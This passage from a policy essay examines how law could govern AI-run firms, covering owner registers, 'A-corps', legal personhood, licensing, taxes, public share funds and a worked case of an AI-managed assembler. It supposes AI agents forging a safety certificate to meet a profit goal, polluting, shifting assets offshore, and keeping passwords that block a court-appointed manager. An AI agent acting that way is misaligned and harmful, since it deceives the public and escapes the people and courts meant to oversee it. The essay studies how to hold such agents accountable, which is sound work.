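In the simpler of two schemes Hadfield and Koh describe, any AI agent that made contracts would have to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be accountable for everything it did. Courts already hold companies responsible for their AI systems in easy cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer.

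Holding an owner liable gets harder as instructions become more general. Few legal systems hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for what an agent had authority to do. Suppose the assembler's owner tells an AI agent to make £1 million, and it forges a safety certificate. The owner can reply that nobody authorised or expected a forgery. A stricter rule would remove that defence, but it would also make owners pay for faults that only the AI developer could have fixed.

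A register is also useless if the names in it are false or missing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that a founder can form a Delaware LLC with little more than the address of a registered office and the name of an agent to receive legal papers. In 2018 LoPucki wanted every company to reveal its real owners and cited a forecast that an earlier bill on the subject had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress later passed such a law, but by March 2025 the Treasury had exempted companies formed in the United States.

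Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI agents and owned by identified humans. A national register would list the owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once the register recorded it. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate that a supplier could check against the register in milliseconds. If an order for 10,000 motors carried the assembler's certificate, the assembler would have to pay for them, no matter which of its thousand agents placed the order. The AI manager could also give an agent a limited certificate, such as one valid only for buying copper this week.

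This would make it much easier to find the right owner, though shareholders may still know very little about what their agents are doing. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They also think the law would have to require A-corps, because too few firms would adopt the form voluntarily.

### Giving agents something to lose

The other option that Hadfield and Koh discuss is to give agents legal personhood, so that people could sue them directly. A court can't imprison an agent, so the agent would need assets of its own that the court could seize.

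The threat of losing money and computing power might deter even agents that don't care about the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that every agent needs both, whatever its goals, and so has a reason to avoid losing them. LoPucki thought it impossible to deter an algorithm from its goals, but for most purposes it is enough to deter it from particular ways of pursuing them. If the assembler's agents want to sell as many washing machines as possible, a court only has to make sure that poisoning the river would lead to fewer sales.

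Suppose the factory can either install a £2 million filter or pollute the river and risk paying £10 million in damages. The filter is cheaper on average if the chance of having to pay is above 20 per cent. But if the company that owns the factory has only £1 million, it can't lose more than that, so it does better without the filter even if a court is certain to find it liable.

Owners of AI-run firms could easily split a business among many companies with very little money in each, because creating an AI entity costs almost nothing. Claudio Zucca makes this point in a paper whose abstract Solum (2026) reproduces in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. A rule that every company must hold some minimum amount would then be much less effective. Many of these companies may also run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once. Insurance works badly against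 that risk because insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

Zucca proposes that courts add up liability across all companies under common control, and that AI developers be liable for defects in their models and hold enough capital to pay. Ordinary solvency standards might not require enough. Insurance regulators use a 99.5 per cent standard, which requires roughly enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. A developer whose model would cause a disaster once in 300 years could meet that standard without setting aside anything for the disaster, so fixing the defect wouldn't reduce the capital it had to hold.

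The Ohio bill contains a narrower version of the first idea. It would let victims seek damages from a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay them. Common control would be harder to establish in an ownerless group of forty companies than in one owned by a single family. A court would have to show that the same agents ran all forty, and much of the evidence would be in records those agents kept.

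AI Frontiers opposes banning personhood now but acknowledges another drawback, which is that an agent that can own enough to pay damages can also keep accumulating property. People who fear that AI-run firms will end up owning the economy may therefore think personhood makes that outcome more likely.

### Licences

Hadfield and Koh also suggest something like the occupational licences that doctors and lawyers need. Agents might need special training before working in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and might have to use approved platforms where officials could monitor them. Licensing suits firms that are hard to punish, because an official can refuse permission before anything goes wrong.

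American states have so far restricted what AI may do in some jobs without going as far as licensing it. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law barring lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). Tennessee has banned developers from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to LexBlog (2026).

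California's package also forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based only on a decision by software. Where an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Andon Market would probably have met this requirement when it dismissed the worker who kept arriving late, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation first. A manager who approved 200 recommendations in a morning, with little time to consider each one, might also meet it.

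Nobody needs an occupational licence to make washing machines. The assembler would mostly need licences as it expanded into other industries, for example to lend money to customers, run a power station or mine copper.

### Bank accounts and buildings

A firm that pays staff and suppliers normally needs a bank, and banks are supposed to know who their customers are, but identity checks have sometimes been poor. LoPucki describes a test in which J. C. Sharman emailed 54 firms that set up companies for clients. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing to form a company without independent proof of identity. Sharman's Nevada company then opened an online account with one of America's five largest banks, using a scanned driving licence that showed an old address. Sharman published the results in 2011, and some of these gaps may have closed since.

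An AI-run firm might be able to use digital currency instead of a bank, but governments can regulate the exchanges where it would convert that currency into ordinary money. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that Bitcoin let software do business without the traditional financial system. The firm would still have to convert some of its currency, because mining companies and tax offices usually want to be paid in ordinary money.

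Companies can move their registration to another country quickly, as LoPucki stresses, but they can't do the same with a factory. An inspector can close a plant and a grid operator can disconnect it without knowing who owns it. So vertical integration makes an AI-run firm easier to reach in one respect, because the firm owns more mines, factories and warehouses that it can't move. But closing them can also hurt people outside the firm. If the assembler owned the only good motor factory, closing it would hurt the assembler's rivals as well as its workers. In Critch's production web, people already depend on the factories by the time they want to shut them down.

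### Taxes and shares

A tax office can tax a firm that has no human owner, as long as there is a company to bill and something to measure. Suppose the assembler earns £100 million, spends £90 million on new machinery and can deduct that spending immediately. A 25 per cent tax on profits then raises £2.5 million. If the firm's capital is worth £1 billion, a 2 per cent annual tax on capital raises £20 million however much the firm reinvests. A capital tax therefore does more to slow the growth of a firm that never distributes its profits. But officials would have to value software and know-how that the firm has never offered for sale.

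Computing is easier to measure, at least in large data centres. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of what AI companies earn when people use their models. This would give AI companies a reason to integrate vertically, because a company that sold agents to independent motor makers would pay the tax, while one that used the same agents in its own motor factory would have no sale to tax. A tax on the computing itself would avoid this, but it might drive data centres abroad.

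Governments could also take shares instead of money. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund for all adult citizens. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 40 per cent of each company after 20 years and just over half after 28.

All these measures change who benefits from firms more than they change who controls them. A fund with 40 per cent of the shares would get 40 per cent of the dividends, but a firm that reinvests all its profits pays none, and the fund could change that only if its shares carried enough votes, which they might not. When LoPucki wrote, Mark Zuckerberg held 55.9 per cent of the votes at Facebook, so he could have outvoted a fund that owned every other share. When the American government bought about a tenth of the chip maker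 Intel in 2025, it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A public fund could insist on full voting rights, but whoever managed it would then have a say in most large companies, which would also concentrate power.

An ownerless firm has no shareholders to tax or dilute. A law requiring it to issue shares to a public fund would at least give it an owner.

### A worked case: one firm, four moves

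Suppose a British family owns the assembler and AI agents run it. The agents form a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands to own the group's motor designs, one in Delaware to hold its cash and one in Germany to make motors. The German company builds a factory and sells some of its motors to a rival assembler. The agents then buy a copper mine. Finally, they stop supplying the rival.

| Move | Lever | Who could pull it | What would defeat it |
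|---|---|---|---|
| Forms three subsidiaries | Disclosure of owners, shared liability, tax | Registrars, courts, tax offices | Secret ownership, nominee directors, companies with too little money to pay |
| Builds the motor factory | Building and pollution permits, grid connection | Local authority, inspectors, grid operator | A plant that follows every rule, or a town that badly wants the jobs |
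| Buys the mine | Merger control, mining licence | Competition authorities, the mine's host government | No provable harm to competition, or a government that needs the revenue |
| Stops supplying the rival | Supply contract, dominance law | The rival, courts, competition authorities | An expired contract, other suppliers, or a rival that closes before the ruling |

The subsidiaries are legal, and many human-run groups have a similar structure. Their main effect may be on tax. If the factory earns £10 million and pays £8 million of it to the Cayman company for the use of the designs, a 30 per cent German tax raises £600,000 instead of £3 million. German officials can challenge the size of the payment. Many countries also apply a 15 per cent minimum tax to large multinationals, which could recover £1.2 million of the difference.

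Governments have many ways to intervene in the factory, but little reason to, because it adds jobs and another source of motors. The mine is a better opportunity for intervention. Its host government could make the licence conditional on selling copper to all buyers on equal terms, and that condition would bind the mine wherever its owner was registered. A competition authority would probably allow the purchase if buyers could get copper elsewhere.

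Once the agents stop supplying the rival, a contract may help it more than a regulator. If the contract required a year's notice, the rival would have a year to find another supplier and could sue at once if the motors stopped earlier. A dominance case could take five years. Without a notice clause, the rival would have to hope for a temporary court order.

If the assembler had no members, because its founder left as Bayern describes, the permits, the grid connection and the mining licence would work as before. The tax office could still bill the company and seize the factory if nobody paid. But if a court ordered the group to resume supplies, it would have no family to threaten with contempt. The German company's human director could receive the order, but a nominee might know nothing about the business and could resign immediately. The court could freeze the company's German accounts or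 appoint somebody to run the factory. That person could easily enter the factory, but to make any motors would need either the agents' passwords or engineers who could run the machines without them.
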